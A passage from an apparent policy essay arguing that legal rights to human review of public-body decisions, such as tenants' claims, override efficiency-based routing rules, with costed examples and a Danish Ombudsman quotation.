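The rule is unsuitable for deciding whether to respect a legal right. In 2008 the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman accepted that public bodies want to be as efficient as possible, but wrote that efficiency "must yield for essential considerations of due process" (Røhl's translation). If the law entitles the tenant to a decision by a person, the office can't refuse her one just because the review would prevent only £2 of harm.

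It should therefore first set aside the claims that the law requires an official to review, and apply the rule to the others. The cost depends on which right the law gives tenants. If the law required an official to review every claim, the office in the example would have to choose the £6.56 million policy, which costs £3.06 million more than the cheapest. If tenants instead had the right to a review on request, as they would in Finland, and 3,000 asked for one, the reviews would cost £120,000. Some of those tenants would have noticed a mistake that the routing missed, such as one involving a month of extra shifts.
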